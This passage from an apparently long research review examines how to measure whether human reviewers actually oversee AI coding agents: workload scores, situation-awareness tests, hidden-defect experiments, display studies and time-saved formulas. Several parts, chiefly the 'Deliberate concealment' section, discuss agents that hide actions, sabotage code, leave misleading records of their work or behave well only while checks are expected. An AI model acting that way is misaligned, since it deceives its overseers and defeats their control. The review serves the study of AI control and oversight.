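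A 57.4% lower score does not mean 57.4% less mental work, for the reasons given above. Part of the fall may reflect the shorter tasks. If each minute with the agent had been as demanding as a minute with the assistant, the accumulated workload would still have dropped by 61.7%. Developers who rated the task as a whole would then have given much lower ratings, while those who rated a typical minute would have given the same ones. The result for correctness is also uncertain, because an experiment with 24 people could easily miss a moderate change in quality.

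*When Help Hurts* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured both what people did and how they felt. It had 60 participants work on three Python programming tasks, and compared work without AI with three forms of AI help: inline suggestions, a chat window and structured prompts. All three forms used the same language model, so any differences between them came from how people interacted with it. AI help reduced workload, shortened the tasks and improved correctness. But stress and fatigue rose over the course of the tasks, and an index of checking effort statistically accounted for part of the increase.

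Fan and colleagues call this index verification load. They built it from failures, the time before the code first compiled, churn (how much code people rewrote), pauses and switches. It can capture effort that people have forgotten by the time they fill in the questionnaire, and it could detect checking work even when people rate their workload lower. Its link with fatigue doesn't prove that checking caused the fatigue, since a difficult problem could increase both. Behaviour can also be hard to interpret. A long pause may mean careful reading or a phone call, and a person who accepts everything without reading it will pause and rewrite very little. Most of the evidence comes from a single session, so it doesn't show the effects of months of checking.

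People may be less engaged when an AI writes the code, judging by some bodily signals. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues recorded students at universities in Bari and Copenhagen as they programmed with and without AI. The study was a registered report, meaning reviewers accepted the plan before the researchers had results. With AI, the ratio between theta and alpha brain rhythms was lower during the first task, and participants blinked more during the second. Burelli and colleagues interpret both as consistent with reduced mental engagement. Skin conductance and heart-rate variability did not distinguish the two conditions.

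Skin conductance correlated with performance only when people worked without AI. Of the six NASA-TLX scales, only physical demand showed the same pattern, which is strange because the participants were sitting at a computer. With six scales to compare, that result might be due to chance. The experiment gives little support to the idea that ratings of mental demand or effort indicate how well someone is working with an AI.

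### Easy work and neglected work

A low NASA-TLX score from someone who supervises an AI may mean that the job was easy, or that the person wasn't really doing it. Hart and Staveland wrote that people who face very high demands can reduce the workload they experience by dropping tasks, lowering their standards or refusing to try any harder. A reviewer with five hundred requests to get through could do all three by approving them unread, and might then truthfully report low mental demand, little time pressure and hardly any effort.

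The performance scale can lower the score further, because people rate their own success. A reviewer who feels confident but has missed several defects will probably rate their performance as good, which is a low number on this scale. In the worked example, changing the performance rating from 40 to 10 lowers the weighted score by four points.

Careful checking may produce a higher NASA-TLX score. Burelli and colleagues cite a 2024 eye-tracking study of developers validating code from a language model. Developers who knew where the code came from performed better but had a higher workload, so choosing the condition with the lower NASA-TLX score would have meant choosing worse performance. Babaei and colleagues note that people can also keep up their performance for a while by putting in more effort. If reviewers do this, their NASA-TLX scores might show that they are struggling before the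 usefulness score falls.

The passive supervision in Appelt and Glauben's experiment fits either explanation. The agent may have done the tasks well enough to leave the developers little to do, or the developers may have let through code that they would have questioned if they had read it closely. If they had averaged 50 with the assistant, for example, a 57.4% reduction would have put them at about 21 with the agent, not far above the 12 to 15 points that people score for merely waiting. Equally good code would not show that the developers were ready to notice a flaw that an agent had introduced on purpose.

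Research on watch-keeping gives another reason to be suspicious of very low scores. Hart notes that the workload of watching for a rare signal can be extremely high, even though the task looks easy, and cites 1996 research by Warm, Dember and Hancock that attributes this to boredom. Better design can reduce the workload, so a low score is possible. But if someone claims to have watched an agent closely for hours and reports almost no workload, they are describing an experience quite unlike that of people in watch-keeping experiments.

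The two sets of findings don't necessarily conflict. Appelt and Glauben compared supervision with more active programming, while the watch-keeping research concerns people whose whole job is to watch for signals. Those people also know that the researchers will count the signals they miss. A developer whose agent is nearly always right may have no such reason to stay alert, and can escape the boredom by doing something else. However, Harvard Business Review's *When Using AI Leads to “Brain Fry”* (2026) describes patterns of AI use that cause mental fatigue.

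To interpret a fall in the score, a company needs to know whether reviewers are still checking as carefully. If they spend as long on each request as before and catch the same share of planted errors, the work has probably become easier. If they spend a few seconds on requests that used to take minutes and catch fewer of the errors, they have probably stopped reading.

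## How can we test whether a supervisor knows what an AI is doing?

Researchers can test whether a reviewer knows what the agent is doing by asking factual questions about the work, or by planting an error to see whether the reviewer finds it. A workload score can't show this. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews, counts 38 tools for measuring situation awareness, including factual questions, self-ratings, observers' ratings, and bodily signals such as eye movements.

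### Three levels of awareness

Most of these tools rely on Endsley's theory, which divides situation awareness into three levels: perception (what is going on), comprehension (what it means) and projection (what will happen next). A developer might see that a test has failed without knowing which change broke it. A developer who knows both might still not expect the agent to respond by deleting the test.

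For a person supervising a coding agent, the questions might look like this:

| Level | Sample question | How a researcher could find the true answer |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | How many of the project's tests are failing right now? | Read the latest test results |
| Comprehension | Which of the agent's changes made the login test fail? | Undo the changes one at a time and rerun the test |
| Projection | If you approve the current plan, which file will the agent edit next? | Let the agent continue and see |

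Projection is the hardest to score because an agent restarted from the same point may do something different. A researcher could run it several times and accept the most common outcome as the right answer.

Some researchers think three levels oversimplify how people keep track of a situation. Others, according to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, locate awareness in the whole system of people, tools and displays rather than in one person's head. On that view, a developer and an excellent log may together have good awareness even if the developer remembers very little. This disagreement affects how researchers should ask their questions, especially whether they should let people look up the answers.

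### Freezing the task or asking while it runs

The best-known method is Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). In a session with a coding agent, the researcher would pause the agent at a moment the developer couldn't predict, blank the screen and ask several questions like those in the table. The agent would then continue until the next pause. Afterwards the researcher would score the answers, preferably with a separate score for each level, because a single total could hide that a developer noticed what was happening but didn't understand it.

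With the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the agent keeps working and the screen stays visible while the researcher asks questions one at a time. The developer can put off each question until a convenient moment. The researcher records whether the answer is right and how long it takes. A developer who is following the work closely might answer at once, one who knows where to look might need a few seconds, and one who has lost track would have to search.

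In the Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), people rate their own awareness on a set of scales after the task instead of answering factual questions. SART is easy to administer, doesn't interrupt the task, and uses the same form for almost any job, whereas SAGAT requires a detailed analysis of each job before anyone can write the questions.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT with SPAM. One of its main criteria was sensitivity, the percentage of studies in which a method detected a difference in awareness that theory predicted, such as a difference between two display designs. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and SPAM's was 64%. Some researchers had used SAGAT in ways that weakened it, such as freezing the task only once or twice, or combining all the answers into one score. In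 the 64 studies that followed the intended procedure, SAGAT's sensitivity was 94%.

These figures favour SAGAT, but they depend on the predictions having been right. If a new display made no difference to anyone's awareness, a method that correctly found no difference would count as insensitive. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study that found no effect, which would raise the figures for both methods. Endsley was also assessing her own technique. *Measuring Situation Awareness*, by a different team, nevertheless recommends SAGAT as current best practice, mainly because it has more evidence behind it than any rival has. The same review found little evidence about SAGAT's reliability (how consistent its scores are).

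### Memory and interruption

Because SAGAT hides the screen, people have to answer from memory. A developer who has forgotten a file's name but could find it in two seconds would get the question wrong. Endsley found no support for a relationship between SAGAT scores and working memory, so high scores don't seem simply to reflect a good memory. It is still unclear how much a particular supervisor needs to remember. A pilot with seconds to react can't stop to look up the altitude, but a developer deciding whether to accept a change usually has time to open the file.

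SPAM seems better suited to that kind of work because it allows people to look things up. But SPAM scores correlate with workload, which suggests that they partly measure how busy people are. People can also postpone a question until things calm down, so their answers may not reflect how aware they are in hectic moments, when a supervisor is most likely to lose track.

The other common worry is that these tests interrupt the work. Endsley found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload in six of the 15 studies that checked, while SAGAT did so in none of the 11 that checked it. This is surprising, because stopping the whole task, as SAGAT does, sounds more disruptive than asking a question during it. One possible explanation is that work doesn't pile up during a freeze. Other reviewers still warn that freezes can alter the awareness they are meant to measure. They also warn that freezes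 are impractical in real operations, though coding agents are easier to pause than aircraft.

A question can change what people do next even if it doesn't slow them down. A developer who couldn't say how many tests were failing will probably monitor the tests from then on. Researchers can reduce this effect by asking varied questions about a wide range of facts, but they can't eliminate it.

Knowing the right facts doesn't guarantee good work. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate positive association between awareness and task performance. Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2022) examined the concern that situation awareness may not capture enough of the mental processes that performance depends on. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors therefore has to measure error detection as well as awareness.

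### Confident reviewers and hidden defects

Self-ratings are the easiest of these measures to collect and probably the least trustworthy. *Measuring Situation Awareness* describes a 2020 analysis in which Endsley found that SART scores usually had no significant correlation with answers to factual questions, but did correlate with confidence and NASA-TLX scores. People who do well at a task may also rate their awareness more highly afterwards, even if they had little idea what was going on.

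A recent experiment shows how far a reviewer's confidence can diverge from what they catch. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people use a coding agent to write six short Python functions. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a visible failure, so it failed the automatic checks and came with a comment exposing the problem. In the last two it had a hidden defect but passed the checks. The researchers told participants beforehand that the checks covered only basic functions and that passing them didn't guarantee correct code.

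Participants readily spotted the visible failures. Of the 71 hidden defects with a usable result, they found and fixed 28, or 39%. In 34 of the other 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Confidence was only slightly higher when they had fixed the defect than when they had missed it. Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. The share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second, but their average confidence hardly changed.

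Participants who rated themselves as more skilled programmers fixed more of the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. Experience with delegating work to AI agents made no detectable difference. The groups were small. The six beginners fixed about two of 12 defects, and the seven advanced programmers fixed about eight of 14. The trend is plausible, but with such small groups and self-rated skill, the percentages are not reliable estimates of detection rates for programmers in general.

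Whether a defect got fixed depended at least as much on the defect as on the person. In a billing task, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them, and participants fixed this in 75% of cases. In a timetable task, the code merged classes that ran back to back, and only one participant in 12 fixed it. The overall figure of 39% therefore depends on which defects the researchers chose.

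### Feeling careful, looking careful and catching the error

Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work, which the researchers measured with ratings of confidence and thoroughness. Behavioural oversight is what people visibly do, such as rereading the requirements, inspecting the code or running extra tests. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect.

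Most participants would have looked careful to an observer, because in 65 of the 71 cases they did something beyond the compulsory check. In 23 cases this was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In 40 cases they examined risks specific to the task, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that exposed the defect. They overlooked what the evidence meant in five of those 35 cases, and recognised the defect but failed to fix it in four more. They repaired the defect in the other 26, and in two further cases they repaired it by inspecting and editing the code by hand.

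In the billing task, some tests would have been more useful than others. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed the missing refunds, and neither might testing a cancelled charge, though that sounds sensible. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have revealed the defect immediately, because the balance should have been zero. An observer who counted tests would have given all three equal credit.

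Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence, provided that the researchers compared each person's ratings across tasks. Sixteen participants caught one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher (out of 5) on the task where they caught the defect. This may partly be hindsight, since finding a defect is a good reason to believe you checked properly. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they resolved the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), but some of that time must have gone into repairing it.

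Heart and breathing measures didn't distinguish caught defects from missed ones, and eye movements didn't do so reliably. Participants who resolved a defect spent a larger share of the time not typing than those who didn't (about 62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Using constant typing as a measure of attention would therefore have been misleading.

The experiment used short tasks and planted defects, so it may not reflect a day's work on a large codebase. Some participants said the low stakes gave them little reason to check closely. Others became suspicious after seeing their first results, a warning that everyday reviewers seldom get. They then looked for traps, which probably helped them in the second half.

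### Clearer displays

If people miss errors because the agent's work is hard to follow, a better display should help them catch more. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested this in three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent used a web browser to answer questions and run errands, and showed a long record of its steps.

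In the first study, participants worked with the agent on several tasks at once. One was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. The most common error was that the agent estimated a child's ticket price when it couldn't find the real one, which happened in six attempts. Only three of the participants noticed. Many people found the record wordy and tedious to revisit.

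The second study compared three shorter displays. Participants did worst with a flowchart of the agent's steps, recognising only 39% of wrong answers. They did best with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, recognising 65%, but they also took longest with it. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the gap. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. A supervisor can understand an agent's plan and still not know that the agent carried it out badly.

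For the third study, the researchers combined the list with the full record and added links between each requirement and the supporting evidence. They then compared this display with the original:

| Measure | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

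The difference in accuracy is two judgements out of 48, far too few to show an improvement. The gain in speed is also uncertain, since its 95% interval includes the possibility of no effect. The rise in confidence among people who had accepted a wrong answer is the largest of the three effects, but its interval only just excludes zero. Participants could also use the browser to do the task themselves, which may have reduced the difference between the two displays. Still, a company that judged the new display by its reviewers' speed and confidence would have approved it with little evidence that they made better decisions.

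Developers who run several agents at once must also keep track of them all. In *ParallelPilot*, Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 developers a dashboard that showed what each agent was doing and which ones needed attention. Throughput rose by 63% in short tasks, and participants reported better situation awareness. They did not report significantly more control or more success in redirecting the agents. The awareness result is a self-rating, with the weaknesses already described, but the contrast makes sense because a dashboard can show that an agent has stopped without helping the developer judge its code.

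*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* reports that showing operators more about how a system works tends to improve their awareness and performance, but some designs also make the job more mentally demanding. It also notes that supervisors need the authority and time to intervene. Without these, a supervisor could answer every question about the agent correctly and still be unable to stop it.

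### More automation, less awareness

A display has limited effect if the job gives people little reason to stay informed. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments to find out what happens as machines take over more of a task. They ranked the versions of the task in each experiment from least to most automated and compared that order with the results. Their measure, Kendall's tau, runs from −1 to +1. It is positive if an outcome tends to rise with automation and negative if it tends to fall.

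| Outcome | Experiments | Average tau |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The trade-off between routine work and recovery is fairly clear, but the findings on awareness and workload are weaker. Awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments, did not change in four and rose in two. The workload result narrowly missed statistical significance, and in two experiments workload rose sharply. The awareness figure also combines SAGAT-style questions, self-ratings and errors that the researchers took as signs of poor awareness, and these don't all measure the same thing.

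Onnasch and colleagues found that the trade-off was steepest when automation went beyond analysing information and began to choose actions. In the six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose actions, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The −0.90 is tentative because only two of the six experiments report performance after a failure. A coding agent goes well beyond analysing information, since it decides what to change and then changes it.

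In these experiments, failure meant a complete breakdown, after which people did the task by hand. When a coding agent fails, it more often keeps working and produces something wrong, so its supervisor has to notice the failure before taking over. Jamieson and Skraaning, two researchers who debated these findings, doubt that experimental data can predict performance in any reasonably complex system. Companies that use agents can reasonably take the direction of the results as a warning, but the numbers may not apply to agents.

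Newer evidence also casts doubt on whether people get a lighter workload in return. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on drivers' workload as mixed. In *The Vibe Paradox*, Schutz, Choudhuri and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 11 people who coded with a chat assistant in one session and an agent in another. An index of mental load was, if anything, higher with the agent. This conflicts with the large drop in self-reported workload that Appelt and Glauben found, but the brain-activity study was small, its sessions lasted 20 minutes, and the two tools could run different language models.

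Schutz and colleagues also observed that participants read the code to verify changes when they used the assistant, but with the agent they described what they wanted the app to do and then checked the running app. They could presumably have answered questions about how the app behaved, but they could easily have missed a flaw with no visible symptoms.

### Deliberate concealment

Factual questions test whether people know the things the experimenter thought to ask about. This works well for an aircraft, where specialists can list in advance what a pilot needs to know. It works less well for an agent that may be hiding something, because the important fact could be one that nobody thought to list. A direct question would also prompt the developer to check. A developer who is asked "Has the agent opened any files it didn't need?" will go and look, so the researcher won't learn whether the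 developer would have wondered about it unprompted.

The answers used to score the developer can also be wrong. In a laboratory the researcher knows what happened, but in ordinary work the correct answers may have to come from the agent's own records. If those records are incomplete, they will mislead the researcher and the developer in the same way, and the developer's wrong answers will be marked correct. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built their display from the agent's account of its work, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete appeared as complete. Any question whose answer came from that display would have the same problem.

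Projection is open to a similar objection. An agent that behaved normally almost all the time would be easy to predict, so its supervisor would score well on questions about what it would do next. The score would show that the supervisor understood the agent's usual behaviour, which a harmful agent would have reason to imitate.

Planted errors are closer to what control researchers need, because nobody tells the reviewer where to look. But the hidden defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were ordinary programming mistakes, and the agent didn't try to explain them away. People might do worse against deliberate sabotage, and Long and colleagues cite a study of more than 100 developers in which most failed to detect it. Control evaluations already include simulated attacks, so researchers could ask the human reviewers factual questions in the same test. If reviewers who answered well caught no more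 attacks than those who answered badly, the questions would be a poor measure of whether a reviewer can control an untrusted model.

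## How much time is saved once checking and waiting are counted?

Catching errors takes time, even for a skilled reviewer, and that reduces the time the AI saves. Companies can measure the remaining savings in several ways, and the results can differ a lot. Suppose a developer spends ten minutes writing instructions, an agent works for 40 minutes, and the finished change waits two hours for a colleague, who reviews it in 15 minutes. The task took 25 minutes of people's time, but the turnaround time was more than three hours. If the team keeps many agents running, its throughput could still be dozens of tasks a day.

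Throughput is also easy to inflate. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that AI can lead developers to write longer code that does the same job, or to split one change into several. Both raise measured throughput without any more work getting done. Anthropic reported that its staff added eight times as much code per day to its projects in the second quarter of 2026 as they did in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), writing for METR, estimates that coding agents more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers, which is far less than an eightfold increase. The estimate assumes that the new code is as good as the old and no wordier, and others at METR disagree with it.

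### Time saved and errors let through

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, proposes that researchers always report two figures together. Both compare a complete way of working with AI against a complete way of working without it, up to the moment when the worker hands over the result:

time saved = 1 − (average worker time with AI ÷ average worker time without AI)

excess escaped defects = share of results with a defect with AI − share with a defect without AI

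An independent auditor looks for the defects in finished work from both conditions without knowing which is which. Lijo, an independent researcher, gives the example of two analysts who use the same AI to write a brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes. Comparing only their times would favor the second analyst, whose brief still contains two wrong figures.

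If a tool saves time and lets through no more defects than before, the decision is easy. If it saves time but lets through more defects, a company has to decide how many minutes a defect is worth. Lijo calculates the point at which the tool stops paying:

break-even defect cost = minutes saved per task ÷ extra defects per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task saves 1,800 minutes over 100 tasks. If it also lets through three extra defects in those 100 tasks, it breaks even when each one takes 600 minutes to deal with later. The company comes out 1,200 minutes ahead if each defect takes 200 minutes, and 1,200 minutes behind if each takes 1,000.

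Lijo applies this to an experiment in which consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, consultants took 37.7 minutes on average and 84.5% got the right answer. With GPT-4 and some advice on how to use it, they took 26.2 minutes and 60% got it right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 percentage points of wrong answers, so it was worth using on this task only if someone could catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes (11.5 ÷ 0.245). That seems unlikely for advice that a client has already acted on.

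The same calculation works in reverse for monitoring, which usually adds time and removes defects. Monitoring that adds ten minutes to each task and stops two defects per 100 tasks is worthwhile if each defect would otherwise cause more than 500 minutes of lost time. Unlike a usefulness score, this calculation includes the reviewer's time.

The figure is less precise than it looks because it depends on a small difference between two defect rates. The break-even cost is 1,800 minutes if the tool in the first example really lets through one extra defect per 100 tasks, but 360 minutes if it lets through five. An auditor would need to examine more than 1,000 results from each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the defect rate from 5% to 8%.

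It also suits ordinary mistakes better than sabotage. A company can estimate the cost of a typical bug from past bugs, but it has no such record for deliberate harm by a model, and one successful act of sabotage might cost more than thousands of bugs. So a control evaluation still needs a separate safety score.

### A ceiling on the speed-up

A person who uses AI has to specify the task, wait for the result and check it, and then repair whatever is wrong. The total time is the sum of these four parts. Since repairs can't take less than zero minutes, the total is at least as long as the first three parts together, which puts a limit on the speed-up:

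speed-up ≤ unaided time ÷ (time specifying + time waiting + time checking)

A two-hour task might need ten minutes of instructions, five minutes of waiting and 25 minutes of checking when an AI does it. The speed-up then can't exceed 120 ÷ 40, or three times, even if the AI's work is perfect. An AI that is ten times faster would raise the limit only to about 3.4 times. Halving the checking time would raise it to about 4.4 times.

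Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, provide the figures to calculate this ceiling for professional work. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark built from tasks in 44 occupations, such as law, nursing and software development. For its public set of 220 tasks, experts reported an average of 404 minutes of work per task. Experts who graded the AI's work took an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a task, and the researchers used this as an estimate of review time. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the experts if nobody checked its work, so it needed about 4.5 minutes per task. Lijo puts these numbers into the formula:

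ceiling = 404 ÷ (4.5 + 109) = 3.56

Even if GPT-5 had answered instantly, the ceiling would have been only 3.7.

Patwardhan and colleagues' own estimates are much lower than the ceiling, because they include the cost of failed drafts. In their first scenario, an expert reviews one draft and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task by hand. In the second, the expert keeps asking for new drafts until one is good enough. If *w* is the share of drafts that pass, which was 39% for GPT-5, the speed-ups are:

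one try = 404 ÷ [4.5 + 109 + (1 − *w*) × 404] = 1.12

repeated tries = 404 ÷ [(4.5 + 109) ÷ *w*] = 1.39

The first scenario saves time only if *w* is more than about 28%, because the expert spends 113.5 minutes on every draft and avoids 404 minutes of work only when a draft passes. GPT-4o fell well below this threshold:

| Model | Share of drafts that pass | Speed-up with no review | One try | Repeated tries |
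|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 | 1.12 | 1.39 |

GPT-4o was the fastest of the four models without checking, but it was the only one that slowed the expert down when its work was checked.

Some assumptions behind these estimates tend to understate the time the AI saves. A draft passes only if a grader prefers it to a human expert's work, yet graders most often judged GPT-5's losing drafts acceptable but weaker. The estimates also assume that the expert redoes a failed draft from scratch, when a small correction might be enough. Lijo therefore lets the time needed to fix a failed draft range from nothing to a full redo, and concludes only that the speed-up from one try lies between 1.12 and 3.56. Other assumptions tend to overstate the savings. The formulas treat review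 as perfect and leave out the harm from catastrophic mistakes, though graders labelled about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts catastrophic.

These models are now old, but *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used the same 220 tasks with newer ones. Experts who worked with Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.7 took about 23% less time on average than experts who worked alone, a speed-up of about 1.3. The assisted time was measured directly and includes prompting, waiting, reviewing and correcting. Different people worked in the two conditions, so part of the difference may come from the people.

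Zeinali and colleagues also ran GLM 5.2, a model with publicly available weights, without human help. It took an average of 22.7 minutes and cost $1.92 per task. They estimate that it saved 98 minutes of expert time per task, counting a saving only when an AI judge rated its output at least as good as an unaided expert's. The estimate leaves out human review, which would use up the entire saving if every output needed it and each review took 109 minutes, as it did for GDPval's graders. This comparison is rough because the two papers timed their experts separately, but it shows that the time saved depends heavily on whether someone has to review the output.

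### How much checking is worth the time

The ceiling takes checking time as given, but reviewers can choose how long to spend. Lijo models checking as a search in which each extra minute is less likely to reveal a defect than the one before. In one example, a defect takes five minutes to find on average and ten minutes to repair, but costs 600 minutes if it escapes. Checking then pays only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time in minutes is:

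5 × ln(error rate ÷ 0.85%)

This gives about 12 minutes per draft for an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, and less than one minute for an AI that is wrong 1% of the time. Reviewers check the more reliable AI's drafts less, so the work gets faster, but the same share of defects, 0.85%, escapes in both cases. This result is exact only under the model's assumptions, such as that a draft has at most one important defect.

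A reviewer who overestimates the AI will check too little. If the reviewer in this example believes the AI makes a tenth as many errors as it does, checking and repairs can take about 12 minutes less per task. But the company loses 33.5 minutes per task overall once it deals with the extra defects.

Lijo tested this by having an AI reviewer check 40 AI-written briefs, each containing nine financial figures. One error was planted in 30% of the briefs. When the reviewer had the true error rate, it caught every planted error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it looked up about seven fewer figures per brief, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. Based on the time values in the reviewer's instructions, checking less saved 21 minutes per brief but lost 135 minutes per brief later. This was one AI model following explicit instructions about these time values, so people might behave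 differently.

Choosing the amount of checking this way has a further problem when the model is untrusted. Lijo calculates that 352 drafts in a row would have to pass a full check before a company could be 95% confident that the error rate was below 0.85%. Such a run would be reasonable evidence about honest mistakes, but much weaker evidence about a model that might behave well while it expects checks and cause harm after they stop.

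### METR's trials with software developers

The best-known measurement of time saved comes from a randomised trial that Becker and colleagues ran for METR in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on 246 real issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The researchers randomly decided for each issue whether the developer could use AI. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

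Issues took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%, which was about 40 percentage points from the measured result. Experts were further off, with economics experts predicting 39% less time and machine learning experts predicting 38% less.

Screen recordings showed that, on issues where they could use AI, developers spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' expertise contributed to the slowdown, because they already knew these large projects well and the AI lacked much of that knowledge. The researchers warned that the result might not apply to new projects or unfamiliar code.

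The 19% is a typical proportional change per issue. Lijo re-analysed the data and found that total hours rose by 24%, which is closer to what a manager would want to know. Developers did each issue only once, with or without AI, so nobody can say which issues the AI helped with. According to Lijo, the data are consistent with AI having saved time on anywhere from 3% to 82% of issues.

Measurements can also miss the time spent finishing AI-written code if they stop too early. METR (2025) examined code that an agent had written on its own and estimated that changes that passed the automatic tests still needed an average of 26 minutes of work before a project could accept them. METR reviewed only 15 changes, but its later study of maintainers also found that passing tests was a poor guide to acceptance.

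METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By then many developers were using agents such as Claude Code. METR (2026) reported in February that tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because the people and tasks with the most to gain from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made both problems worse. It believes AI sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that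 the trial is only very weak evidence of how much more.

TFD (2026) re-analysed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 6% speed-up overall and a 12% speed-up for tasks on which developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. This fits METR's explanation, since developers were most likely to hold back those tasks.

The second trial also had trouble measuring time. Developers who used agents often worked on something else while they waited, and some found it hard to say how long each task had taken. METR plans to try other designs, including shorter and more intensive experiments, fixed tasks, and trials in which each person uses AI for all of their tasks or none.

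### Estimates without a comparison group

Because trials have become harder to run, researchers increasingly rely on surveys and records of AI use, which tend to give much larger estimates of the speedup than trials do. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When respondents were asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answer was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. The two answers can differ because people use AI for things they would not otherwise have bothered to do, such as building an attractive dashboard for data they could have read in a table.

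METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew how badly developers had misjudged their speed in 2025. Their work may also have been less suited to AI.

An exploratory analysis by METR (2026) used 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven staff members in January 2026. An AI model estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed for the successful work, and the researcher divided this by the time the person had spent. This ratio ranged from 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio ran an average of more than two main agents at once, while the others averaged between 1 and 1.5.

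The researcher treats these figures as a loose upper limit. They cover only tasks for which people chose to use the agent, and they count work that nobody would have done by hand. They also leave out the rest of the day. A person who works four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings has done 20 hours' worth of work in eight, so the speedup for the whole day is 2.5 times.

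Anthropic used Claude to estimate from 100,000 conversations that AI cuts the time for a task by 80%. Conversation logs don't record how long the person spent checking the answer afterwards, or whether a colleague later had to fix it. Epoch AI, a research group, calls its estimate of the time AI saves software engineers an upper bound, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

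### Waiting for a reviewer

A check that takes five minutes can delay the work by much more than that if the reviewer is busy with something else. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives a simple formula for one reviewer who handles items in order of arrival. It assumes that items arrive at random, that review times also vary randomly, and that the reviewer never takes a break:

average time per item, in hours = 1 ÷ (items the reviewer can clear per hour − items that arrive per hour)

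If the reviewer can clear 12 items an hour and 10 arrive, the average time from arrival to approval is 1 ÷ (12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes. The review takes five of those minutes, and the item waits for the other 25. If 11 items arrive each hour, the average rises to 60 minutes. The delay grows quickly because items arrive in bunches, and a reviewer with very little spare time takes a long time to clear each bunch.

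| Items arriving per hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time per item | Average number waiting or under review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 10 minutes | 1 |
| 10 | 83% | 30 minutes | 5 |
| 11 | 92% | 60 minutes | 11 |
| 11.5 | 96% | 120 minutes | 23 |

From the second row to the third, throughput rises by 10% while latency doubles. A manager who looked only at approvals per hour would see an improvement. If arrivals reach 12 an hour, the queue grows for as long as that rate lasts.

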